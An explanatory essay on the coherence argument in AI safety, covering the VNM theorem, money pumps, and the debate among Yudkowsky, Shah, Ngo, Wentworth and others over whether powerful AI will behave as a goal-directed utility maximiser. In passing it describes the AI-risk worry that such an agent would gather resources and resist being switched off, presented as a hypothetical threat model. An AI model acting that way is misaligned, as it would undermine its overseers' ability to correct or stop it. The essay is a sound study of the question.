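# Richard Ngo's claim that coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept

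## The coherence argument and Shah's objection to it

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Under expected utility theory, the standard answer, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence have also used this theory to predict how machines far more capable than people would behave.

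The best-known version of the coherence argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on the now-defunct website Arbital, argues that a strongly enough optimised agent would look to humans like a consistent maximiser of expected utility. In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected that any behaviour fits this description. Two months later Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, went further and argued that "coherent behaviour" has no useful formal meaning when applied to agents in the real world.

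### Outcomes, lotteries and the VNM theorem

The outcome space is the set of mutually exclusive outcomes that an agent's preferences are about. In a toy case, the outcomes are getting a slice of onion, pineapple or mushroom pizza. A lottery assigns these outcomes probabilities that sum to 1, such as a 50% chance of onion and a 50% chance of mushroom. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome a probability of 1.

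In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on preferences over lotteries, now usually called the VNM axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent which prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero, because the part the two gambles share should make no difference.

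The VNM theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and to represent the preferences means that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Yudkowsky gives a small example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one of its apples and flip a fair coin, giving it an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent should accept.

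The theorem can be seen as a way to compress the description of an agent's preferences. Ten outcomes give rise to infinitely many lotteries, so no one could list an agent's choice between every pair of them. If the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers, one utility for each outcome, are enough to reconstruct all those choices. The theorem allows any utilities, so an agent may love pineapple or hate it. Multiplying every utility by 9.2, or adding a million to each, changes none of the agent's choices. The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome. Outcomes could be pizza slices, snapshots of the whole world at one moment (world-states), or complete histories of the universe. Most of the dispute that follows comes from this freedom in choosing the outcomes.

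### Money pumps

The usual argument that a sensible agent should obey the axioms is that an agent which breaks them can end up paying for nothing. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The agent starts with a slice of pineapple and ten cents. It pays one cent to swap the pineapple for onion, then accepts free swaps from onion to mushroom and from mushroom to pineapple. It ends up with the slice it began with and nine cents. If it will pay a cent for every swap, each cycle costs three cents, and after three cycles it has one cent left.

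This is a money pump, a series of trades in which the agent accepts every trade but ends up losing something and gaining nothing. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative (here, keeping the first slice) is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would avoid the pump, so the argument does not show that onion is better than pineapple.

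Independence is a harder case than transitivity, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a version of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that experimenters often find in people. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance at $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m), and multiplying both sides by ten gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

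The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each, so the reversal violates independence, and someone can exploit it to take money from the agent. Suppose a two-digit dice roll decides the result, the agent can win only if the first digit is 9, and a switch, initially set to the 10% gamble, determines which bet applies. The agent pays a cent to switch to the 9% gamble. If the first digit is 9, its choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another cent to switch back. It has then lost two cents and has the same bet it would have had anyway. If the first digit is anything else, the agent wins nothing under either setting and has lost a cent.

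Stories like these are called "coherence theorems", which blurs the difference between the theorems and the arguments for their axioms. The VNM theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and its statement doesn't mention dominated strategies. Money pumps are separate arguments for accepting its axioms, and each makes its own assumptions about what the agent values and which trades it will accept. *There are no coherence theorems*, a later essay on the role of these arguments in the case for AI risk, criticises writers for citing the theorems for more than a decade without checking what they state. The assumption about value matters most for the present dispute, and Yudkowsky does state it. In the 2017 Arbital essay, a hospital administrator, Robert, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Either Robert spends as if each life had one consistent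 price, say $500,000, or moving the same money around would save more people. (Robert need never think of a price; the claim is about how the spending looks from outside.) But the result depends on assuming that Robert cares about lives and not at all about money. If Robert counts a child's life as worth five grandparents', spending that looked wasteful by headcount may not be wasteful.

### Yudkowsky's claim about powerful agents

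So far this is advice for agents. Yudkowsky turns it into a prediction in three steps.

The first is the link between incoherence and loss. Arbital gives the example of an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose, and $50 for a third back to Berkeley, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started.

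The second step is that strong and general optimisation tends to remove this sort of behaviour. The pressure could come from programmers, who would rather their system did not spend money on circular taxi rides, from a reinforcement learning process that rewards the system for dropping them, or from the agent itself, which may notice the expense and stop. Someone or something only has to detect the particular loss and select against it, which doesn't require knowing any coherence theorem.

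The third step explains the word "appear". Perfect coherence takes more computation than any physical agent can do. Yudkowsky's example is a mathematical statement A and a lemma B that helps to prove it. An agent asked how likely A is may give a modest probability. If it is then asked how likely A and B are together, the mention of B may lead it towards a proof, and it may give a higher probability, even though A-and-B can never be more probable than A alone. Even a very advanced agent might make this mistake. But Yudkowsky expects large incoherence that people could specifically predict in advance to disappear. If a human can foresee an incoherence, the agent can fix it with little computation, and if it does the agent enough harm to be worth a human's notice, it is worth fixing. We should therefore reason about such an agent as if it were coherent.

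The article is fairly open about the gaps in its argument. Some incoherence might be harmless, in which case there would be no pressure to remove it. The argument might not apply to some unusual mind designs, or there might be a better decision theory than the one we have.

Discussions of the argument often omit the condition in the title, which limits Yudkowsky's claim to highly optimised agents. An agent could be very intelligent without being highly optimised. Engineers might run a fixed set of known algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building successors. Such a system could be formidable and still go round in predictable circles. Yudkowsky separately claims that powerful agents will in practice be highly optimised. He defends this claim in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* and gave it a probability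 of 75%. He argues that the practical routes to a powerful agent already involve a lot of optimisation, or that an agent that reaches that level of power will go on to optimise itself. Either would be enough to support the claim, so an exception would have to be a powerful agent that was built without much optimisation and never optimises itself.

The coherence argument appeals to people concerned about AI risk because it seems to offer a forecast about machines nobody has built, based on mathematics instead of guesses about engineering. Many researchers already thought expected-utility maximisers were dangerous, since an agent pursuing almost any large aim has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Shah himself had described this worry in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* as the Misspecified Goal argument. On this argument, a very intelligent system will make long-term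 plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against us. If coherence alone were enough to produce such an agent, there would be little hope of building a powerful system that was not one. Yudkowsky drew a more cautious conclusion. In the Arbital article, he allows that an incoherent design might be possible, though difficult, and warns developers against making safety depend on the assumption that an advanced agent will be coherent.

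### Shah's objection

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, grants much of this. If people could spot a superintelligent agent's failures of coherence, so could the agent, so we should expect it to look coherent to us. Shah also grants that we can model it as an expected-utility maximiser, but objects that nothing worrying follows from this, because we can model everything else that way too.

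The proof is a construction. A history h is the full record of what has happened up to some moment, including the agent's own past actions. A policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, including those that never arise. Take any policy at all, sensible or not, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over a run of T steps, the highest possible total of U is T, because no policy can score more than 1 at any step. The original policy scores 1 at every step by definition, so its total is T. A policy that acts differently after any history it reaches loses a point at that step. The original policy scores 1 at every step whichever history the environment's randomness produces, so its expected total is also T and it maximises expected utility.

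The agent with the circular taste in pizza maximises U. After the history in which it holds pineapple and somebody offers onion for a cent, its policy is to pay, so paying earns 1. The next two swaps also earn 1 each, which gives it a perfect score of 3 for one lap. An agent that sensibly refused the first trade could get no more than 2.

Shah's objection is consistent with the VNM theorem. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and Shah's set-up has none, because the observer knows the policy and each action leads to one known next state. Without probabilities, the axioms require little beyond transitive preferences over outcomes. If the outcomes are entire histories of the universe, any behaviour fits transitive preferences, since the observer can rank the history the agent chose above all others. The theorem would rule out more behaviour if the outcomes were world-states. Shah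 replies that preferences over world-states leave out things we care about, and that we have no reason simply to assume an AI system would have them.

The remaining step is from "maximises expected utility" to "goal-directed", Shah's deliberately informal term for behaviour that looks aimed at bringing something about. A robot that constantly twitches because its motors follow a long list of random numbers shows that the first doesn't imply the second. Whatever the list dictates, a U of the kind above assigns 1 to each twitch, so the robot maximises expected utility perfectly, but nobody watching it would say that it was trying to achieve anything.

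Some readers objected that a robot that maximised its twitching would be dangerous, because it might guard its power supply and hoard spare parts to keep twitching. Shah agrees that a superintelligent machine that worked out how to get as many twitches as possible would be a threat, but the robot in the example is a different machine. It just has motors and a list of numbers. If it breaks down it stays broken, and we can always write a utility function that assigns maximum utility to breaking at that moment. A simpler utility function also fits a robot that always twitches. Let a twitch at step t be worth 1/3ᵗ. All the later twitches together are then worth only half as much as the present one, so even an agent that did calculate would never skip a twitch now to secure more of them later.

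Writing down U requires already knowing everything the policy does, so U can't predict anything about the policy. An AI safety argument needs a utility function that predicts behaviour in cases not yet seen, and neither the theorem nor the money pump supplies one. The taxi story seemed to show more because Arbital assumes in passing that the agent has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy. Without that assumption, the $150 the agent spends on three taxi rides isn't necessarily a loss, because the agent might value the rides themselves.

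Shah argues only against inferring from intelligence alone that future AI systems will be goal-directed, which is a narrower conclusion than the post's title may suggest. Shah thinks another argument may well be right: people are likely to build such systems, for instance because they want help achieving their own goals. Shah denies only that the theorems prove this. The post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, and "entail" is the better word because the objection is about what follows logically. Katja Grace's reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise separates the premise that consistent values serve an agent best, whatever it cares about, from the premise that highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. Shah objects to the step from the first premise to the second.

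It is less clear whether Yudkowsky meant to take that step by logic alone. The Arbital article discusses optimised agents, whereas Shah objects to an inference from intelligence, and Yudkowsky later replied that the objection misses how the argument works. But Yudkowsky's prediction is informative only if some behaviour counts as incoherent. If the agent that pays to go in circles and the twitching robot are both coherent, then learning that a powerful agent will appear coherent tells us nothing about what it will do. Shah had shown that all behaviour counts as coherent under one very permissive way of choosing the outcomes. Ngo asked more generally whether any definition of coherent behaviour, for an agent acting in the real world, would exclude some behaviour.

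## Ngo's argument, step by step

Ngo argues that coherent behaviour in the real world is not a well-defined concept. Each definition he tries either fits anything an agent could do or classes goals that reasonable people have as incoherent. Someone can patch the definitions, but any conclusions about agents would then rest on the patches rather than the theorems.

Ngo's argument exists in two versions. He published *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* on his personal blog on 11 February 2019, then substantially rewrote it for an online forum after noticing several problems with the original framing. The blog version now opens with a note in which he doubts that its two definitions are useful but stands by "the broad thrust". The forum version reaches the same conclusion and adds two arguments, one about indifference and one about an agent's beliefs.

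The rewrite also drops the blog version's worry about agents whose goals change. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people sometimes have reason to change theirs, for instance under blackmail. Even in the blog version, Ngo didn't think this mattered much for very capable machines. An agent with no power to act on its utility function loses nothing if the function changes, while an agent that can arrange the world exactly as it likes can only lose. So the more capable the agent, the more reason it has to keep its goals fixed. One reader added that an agent that foresees a change could bargain with its future self, which would be better than letting the two work against each other.

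### From hypothetical preferences to observed behaviour

The VNM theorem describes preferences at a single moment. Its outcomes are mutually exclusive, so once the agent receives one, its ranking of the rest no longer matters and can change. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about the next cash prize. The preferences are also hypothetical, because nobody can offer an agent every pair of lotteries and watch it choose. The lotteries themselves have known, fixed probabilities.

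Yudkowsky's prediction, however, is about what people will see an agent do over time in a world where it has to estimate the probabilities for itself. VNM coherence isn't defined for that situation, so a rigorous version of the prediction needs a new definition of coherence, which Ngo tries to build.

The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and each action leads to the next state with some probability. Ngo treats the whole world as an MDP whose states are world-states. A trajectory is then a complete course of events, made up of all the successive states and actions from beginning to end. This gives two candidates for the outcome space:

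- Preferences over world-states. One outcome occurs at every timestep, and the agent ranks outcomes without reference to anything that happened earlier.
- Preferences over trajectories. Only one outcome ever occurs, and what the agent wants next may depend on the past in any way at all.

The blog version spells out the first candidate with the Bellman equations, which connect the value of a state to the value of whatever can follow it:

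V(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s) is a fixed value for being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. On this definition, an agent has behaved coherently if there is some R for which it has always chosen an action with the highest expected V. So a coherent agent can pass through a bad state to reach a good one, but it can't value the same state differently depending on how it got there.

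### Trajectories

Ngo tests both candidates on the taxi loop, this time from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back, still at $50 a leg. If the agent's preferences are over trajectories, nothing is wrong with the loop, since the agent may prefer courses of events in which it travels in a circle. Yudkowsky uses this loop as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky doesn't have trajectories in mind.

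If an interviewer could elicit the agent's ranking of every pair of lotteries over whole trajectories, that ranking might well violate transitivity or independence, and the theorem would have something to exclude. But an observer in the real world sees only one trajectory, over a limited number of timesteps. Whatever the agent did, some preference function ranks that trajectory above all others, as Shah had pointed out. So if the outcomes are trajectories, a claim about how agents will *appear* is empty. Ngo calls this objection decisive.

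### World-states

Preferences over world-states look more promising because they seem to forbid the taxi loop, but they also forbid goals that seem sensible. Suppose an author wants to write a book that will find at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world determines whether the author has succeeded, because in the year 3000 there may be no record of who read the book in 2400, or somebody may have forged the records. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

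These cases are common. Ngo argues that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously care about the course of events as well as the outcome, and almost everyone does this to some extent. Some proposals for safe AI also depend on how events unfold. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, for instance, relies on services that each use a bounded amount of time and resources, a limit that no single world-state can express.

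A physicist might object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe contains all the information about who read what in 2400. Ngo replies, first, that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. Second, if every state encodes its whole past, then a preference over states can depend on the past in any way, so it has all the problems of preferences over trajectories.

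A particular machine could still care only about world-states, but Ngo's complaint is that no coherence theorem requires it to. Someone who predicts this kind of coherence needs a further argument that advanced AIs will have preferences over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling one. A reader suggested that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more its actions will be only means to that goal, and the more the agent will look like it values features of world-states. Ngo replied that this would be just as true if each "state" covered a stretch of time, which could be a thousand years and so long enough to include the book.

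### Incoherence disappears again

So far, preferences over world-states seem too strict. Ngo then argues that they are also too permissive once we look at real behaviour, and the taxi loop shows how.

Suppose the agent starts in San Francisco with $150 and could stay put at any point, but pays for all three legs. If a state were nothing but a city, its choices would require

u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco), u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose), u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley),

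and no numbers satisfy all three. But a snapshot of the world includes the agent's wallet, so the agent actually passes through four different states:

| State | Utility |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, $150 | 0 |
| San Jose, $100 | 1 |
| Berkeley, $50 | 2 |
| San Francisco, $0 | 3 |

With these utilities, and 0 for every other combination of city and money, each leg takes the agent to an outcome it prefers, so paying every time is rational. The agent ends in the city where it started but with less money, so the first and last states are different outcomes, and the axioms allow the agent to rank them either way.

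To get a contradiction, we must also assume, for example, that more money in the same city is better. Then u(San Francisco, $150) > u(San Francisco, $0), whereas the three legs together imply the reverse. Nearly every traveller would accept this assumption, but it is a claim about what this agent wants, not one of the four axioms. Ngo introduces it by remarking that the money stands for anything the agent values. Arbital acknowledges it in a footnote to the pizza story, and suggests that a reader who doubts the value of a penny can consider the wasted time instead, since an effective agent can often turn time into other things it wants. That is reasonable for most agents, but it still replaces an assumption about money with one about time.

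Even the stipulation about money is not quite enough, because in the real world the agent never returns to the same state. After the journey it is older and remembers travelling, the sun has moved, and it may be sunburned. We would have to stipulate that more money in the same city is better *whatever else has changed*. Without some such stipulation, every choice is between new states, and no series of choices can show that the agent's revealed preferences (the ones an observer infers from its choices) are inconsistent.

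People normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though the second offer leads to a slightly different state, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers having refused one. We also don't usually care about the exact pattern of static on a television, but no coherence constraint forbids an agent from caring about it enormously. We can't remove all these details from the state, because some of them matter. In the blog version, Ngo points out that if the state left out the agent's memories, going from a good place to a bad one and back to learn something would count as incoherent. How finely to divide outcomes is an old problem, and Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, proposed a way to decide it.

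Indifference causes trouble even if states recur. If two options are equally good, it is hardly irrational to pick either, so an agent that is indifferent between all states remains coherent whatever it does. Any behaviour therefore fits the hypothesis that the agent is indifferent to everything. Ngo doesn't think superintelligent machines will be like this, and he allows that we could rule out preferences with too much indifference, but someone has to decide how much is too much. One reader offered a less arbitrary reason to exclude ties. If we draw the values of states at random from a continuous range, the chance that two courses of action are exactly equal is zero. This suggests that exact ties are very rare, but only for agents whose values resemble random draws, and the same reader granted that some subjectivity remains.

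Ngo's last argument concerns beliefs. A real agent doesn't see the whole state of the world, so the right model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent infers the state from what it observes. We can then ask only that the agent do what is best according to its beliefs. But we can't infer those beliefs from behaviour alone, and Ngo thinks we can't in general read them off from an agent's internal workings either. The closest definition Ngo can offer is that an agent is coherent if there is *some* prior (a set of beliefs to start from) and *some* coherent preference function such that the agent, updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, always does what it thinks best.

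Almost any behaviour passes this test. Suppose an agent that cares only about money has gone round the taxi loop three times, at a cost of $450. Its behaviour is coherent if it was certain from the start that completing ten laps earns $10,000, since ten laps cost only $1,500 and nothing in the first three contradicts the belief. If it completes the tenth lap and gets nothing, we can suppose instead that it believed the prize was larger and required twenty laps. An observer sees only a bounded number of actions, so there is always some strange prior that makes those actions coherent. We could require the prior to be reasonable, but there is no agreement about what that means.

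The argument about priors is the hardest of the three to answer, because it still works after we have settled what the agent wants. Stipulating that more money is better, whatever else has changed, answers the examples of the sunburn and the agent that is indifferent to everything, but not the example of the imaginary $10,000.

### What Ngo concludes

With these repairs, Yudkowsky's prediction is roughly that a sufficiently optimised agent will appear coherent with respect to outcomes sorted by the features humans consider important, excluding features that are intrinsically extended in time. The prediction holds only if the agent has a reasonable prior and is not indifferent between too many options. Ngo accepts that this version isn't trivial. But the usual arguments for coherence are mathematical, and "reasonable", "important" and "too many" are not mathematical terms, so Ngo thinks those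 arguments no longer support it. Ngo recommends abandoning "formal coherence as a predictor of real-world behaviour" and using Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness instead. That notion is openly subjective, and it doesn't exclude any of the goals people actually have.

Someone could accept every step so far and conclude only that whoever calls an agent coherent must say which outcomes they mean. Ngo wants to drop formal coherence from forecasting entirely, and his argument for that is rather quick. Applying mathematics to the world always requires informal judgements about what to put in the model. Once we assume that the outcomes are combinations of city and money, that more money is better, and that the agent knows what the taxi rides lead to, it follows strictly that the loop is incoherent. The theorem doesn't establish whether a machine nobody has built will fit the model. That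 is a serious limitation for people who hoped to forecast from mathematics alone, but it doesn't make the model useless for a system we know something about.

### Is VNM the wrong theorem?

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agency, thinks critics like Ngo are attacking the wrong argument. In a review posted under the forum copy of Arbital's 2017 essay, he notes that the essay never mentions the VNM theorem, and says that assuming the debate is about VNM is the most common mistake people make in it. He later said he was referring mainly to Ngo's post.

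Wentworth thinks the important results are different ones, such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and a theorem of Leonard Savage. Roughly, they show that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or wastes resources, meaning it could have had more of some resource without giving up any other. The theorems assume that resources exist and that the system wants more of them, and derive its other preferences from what it spends. This explains how Yudkowsky can give examples of incoherent agents even though some utility function fits any behaviour. The taxi passenger, for example, wastes money by ending up in San Francisco $150 poorer than it needed to be.

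Wentworth is right about the essay, in which Yudkowsky calls the complete class theorem the real argument and admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Ngo had also offered the VNM axioms only as one representative set of constraints. But changing the theorem doesn't remove the difficulties Ngo raises. Under the complete class theorem, as Arbital summarises it, any rule for acting on observations either corresponds to Bayesian updating from *some* prior or does strictly worse than a strategy that does. An observer who may choose any prior can still interpret the three laps of the taxi loop as coherent. Savage's theorem improves on VNM in one way, because it constructs the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. But it starts from the agent's preferences over lotteries, which an observer of real behaviour mostly doesn't know, and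 *There are no coherence theorems* notes that it doesn't mention dominated strategies either.

The assumption about resources is also the same kind of stipulation as "more money in the same city is better". Wentworth says that the existence of suitable resources is not part of the theorems, and that it takes some far from trivial steps to argue that powerful agents will treat anything as such a resource. Wentworth also mentions an idealised financial market as a case in which the theorems' conclusion fails. The market doesn't waste resources, but in general no single expected-utility maximiser is equivalent to it, because the market has internal state that the theorems leave out.

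The objection weakens Ngo's recommendation more than the steps leading up to it. Wentworth's example is a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has to use limited energy efficiently, so a biologist could apply the theorems to it and get falsifiable predictions. Shah agreed in reply that a particular system's limited resources are often obvious, and that the theorems then have real content. Shah objected only to the abstract argument from intelligence. If Wentworth and Shah are right about the bacterium, formal coherence can help predict real-world behaviour, provided someone first identifies what the system uses and what it is short of.

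### Does "predictably stupid" need a formal definition?

Another objection, from a reader of Ngo's post, was that Ngo was asking the wrong question. The reader argued that we obviously don't expect a superintelligent AI to be predictably stupid in the way the taxi loop is, even though it may be hard to write down an MDP in which the loop is incoherent. On this view, the sunburn and the position of the sun make coherence hard to define, but have almost nothing to do with what the AI will do.

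The reader accepted that the thousand-year book shows agents may care about more than world-states. But the reader argued that the outcomes an agent cares about can't be as fine-grained as whole trajectories, because that would allow visibly stupid machines. The right outcome space must lie somewhere between world-states and whole trajectories, and the reader's best guess was that the VNM theorem would have much the same implications there.

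Ngo replied that nobody had argued that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions don't hold. The resemblance is suggestive, but it falls far short of showing that advanced AIs will ruthlessly maximise some simple utility function. Ngo also objected to the word "stupid", because whether behaviour is stupid depends on the agent's goals. He read Yudkowsky as using the theorem to show what kinds of goals superintelligent machines will have. If a machine has goals of another kind, such as following a moral rule, violating the axioms may be its best strategy.

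An idea can be useful before anyone has defined it. A haulage firm doesn't need a theorem to call it a fault when its routing software sends lorries in circles, because it already knows that the lorries are supposed to deliver something and that fuel costs money. In the argument about future AI, the machine's goals are what we are trying to predict, so we can't use them to decide which of its actions would be stupid.

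## Specifying the outcomes so that incoherence is possible

Philosophers debated how finely to describe outcomes long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two kinds of followers of David Hume. An extreme Humean thinks no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The VNM axioms suit a moderate Humean, but Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable.

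### Fine individuation

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This looks like the circular taste in pizza. But Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, and doesn't if the alternative was Rome. So he really has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them consistently:

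home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having turned down mountaineering)

Maurice's explanation is plausible, but anyone whose preferences seem intransitive could give the same kind of explanation. We can always include the rejected option in the description of the chosen one. Then no outcome appears in two different choices, so transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

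James Dreier, in a 1996 essay on rational preference, added that we don't need to mention the rejected options, because three choices happen at different times. Dreier concluded, as Ngo later did with the sunburnt traveller, that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour. Shah came across the essay after writing the 2018 post and said it had basically all of the post's technical content.

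Broome's remedy is to let rationality restrict the descriptions in one of two ways. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow descriptions as fine as we like, but require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either rule would stop the taxi passenger from appealing to the position of the sun. It is less clear whether looking like a coward counts as a relevant difference, so someone has to make that judgement. The remedy also means giving up Hume's view that no single preference is irrational. Mamou disputes that a moderate Humean has to reject every restriction of this kind, but agrees that we can't use standard decision theory to choose the description, since the theory assumes that the description already captures everything relevant to the agent.

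A further problem with using Broome's remedy to make forecasts is that it concerns what a rational agent may care about, whereas Yudkowsky predicts how machines will behave. A machine that cared intensely about television static would be irrational by Broome's standard, but someone might still build one.

Dreier preferred to ask Maurice what he cares about. Would he rather stay at home having turned down Rome, or go mountaineering? Maurice can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer then staying at home is the cowardly option. But if he would prefer to stay at home in that imaginary case, Dreier accepts his three choices as rational. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, his choices are irrational.

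Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing more than staying in, and Rome more than skiing, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case, we need to split Rome into two outcomes. She would still rather ski than stay at home having turned down Rome, so she fails Dreier's test, although her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every imaginary pair, but that would demand far more of the agent. Even a perfect version of the test would rely on what the agent says about choices it can't make, so someone who only watches the agent's behaviour couldn't use it.

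In the 2017 Arbital essay, Yudkowsky also lets the agent decide which differences matter. He says pure logic doesn't prove that all apples have the same utility, because someone can prefer some apples to others.

Yudkowsky treats the Allais paradox similarly. People could defend their choices by saying they get a lot of utility from the comfortable feeling of certainty. He grants that this defence is mathematically proper. However, it implies that people's feelings while deciding matter more than what they are deciding about. That might be true when they are buying a stuffed animal, but it is harder to believe when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. This is a sensible judgement about which differences are worth caring about, the kind that Broome's remedy requires.

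### Grouping trajectories by what optimisers care about

Wei Dai, replying to Ngo's post, suggested a way to specify the outcomes without deciding what is rational. Under this proposal, two trajectories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them in any way. An optimisation process could be a team of engineers, a training algorithm or natural selection. An outcome can extend over time, so a preference for a book that people read for a thousand years is allowed, because somebody might care about that.

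No utility function on Wei Dai's outcome space can reward only the exact sequence of twitches the robot makes. Suppose the robot's list of random numbers makes it twitch left, left, right. Shah's function gives that sequence the maximum utility and gives less to right, left, left. But no engineer or training process is likely to care which of these sequences occurs, so both trajectories belong to the same group and must have the same utility.

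The proposal rules out less than this example suggests. The robot still maximises a function that gives the highest utility to the whole group of trajectories in which it twitches pointlessly. Taking the taxi loop can also still count as maximising utility. Plenty of optimisers care about $150, so the loop belongs to a different group from staying put, and an observer who sees only one trip can rank the loop's group first.

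The proposal does exclude choices that depend on something no optimiser cares about. Suppose an agent choosing between tea and coffee takes tea if a coin lands heads and coffee if it lands tails. If outcomes are whole trajectories, the agent can prefer "heads and tea" to "heads and coffee" and also prefer "tails and coffee" to "tails and tea". If the coin makes no difference to the outcome, the first choice requires u(tea) ≥ u(coffee) and the second requires u(coffee) ≥ u(tea), so the agent must be indifferent between the drinks.

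Ngo replied by endorsing a passage from Shah's post. Shah agrees that nobody would build an AI with a really weird utility function, but points out that this argument relies on empirical facts about humans, or about agent-building processes in general. Ngo and Shah don't think coherence arguments help much if we are using facts like these to work out which goals to expect. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky's claim at least has a reasonable interpretation that isn't vacuous, but wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw from it.

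I'd be wrong to count this as a win for either side.

The grouping gives the claim some content, but all of it comes from facts about what optimisers care about, and nobody has listed those facts.

### A toy theorem about final states

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell specified the outcomes more directly, by stipulating them. In their toy model, a world runs for a fixed number of steps. The agent sees the current state, each action leads to one known next state, and only the final state has value. They proved that some policies in this model are optimal only if every final state is equally good.

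Three pizza slices are enough to show the main case. An agent holds a slice of onion, pineapple or mushroom, can swap it for either of the others for free at every step, and eats whatever it holds at the end. Its policy is always to keep the slice it has. If this policy is optimal, its behaviour at the last step tells us three things:

- It keeps onion when it could have either of the others, so u(onion) is at least as high as u(pineapple) and u(mushroom).
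- It keeps pineapple, so u(pineapple) is at least as high as u(onion) and u(mushroom).
- It keeps mushroom, so u(mushroom) is at least as high as u(onion) and u(pineapple).

All three utilities must therefore be equal. If one slice were worse than another, an agent holding the worse one should have swapped it.

The general proof works backwards from the end. If an optimal policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same step, A and B must be equally valuable at that step. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then be equally valuable too. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value, and Wentworth and Lorell show that this is true only of such policies. If the equalities don't link all the final states, the agent still has real preferences. For example, if it swaps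 pineapple for onion but keeps onion or mushroom, its policy is optimal when onion and mushroom are worth 1 and pineapple is worth 0.

Nobody in this model tries to exploit the agent, so the objection that a real agent would notice a money pump and stop trading doesn't apply. The result also holds approximately. If always keeping its slice never leaves the agent more than some small amount below the best it could do, the values of the three slices differ by at most that amount.

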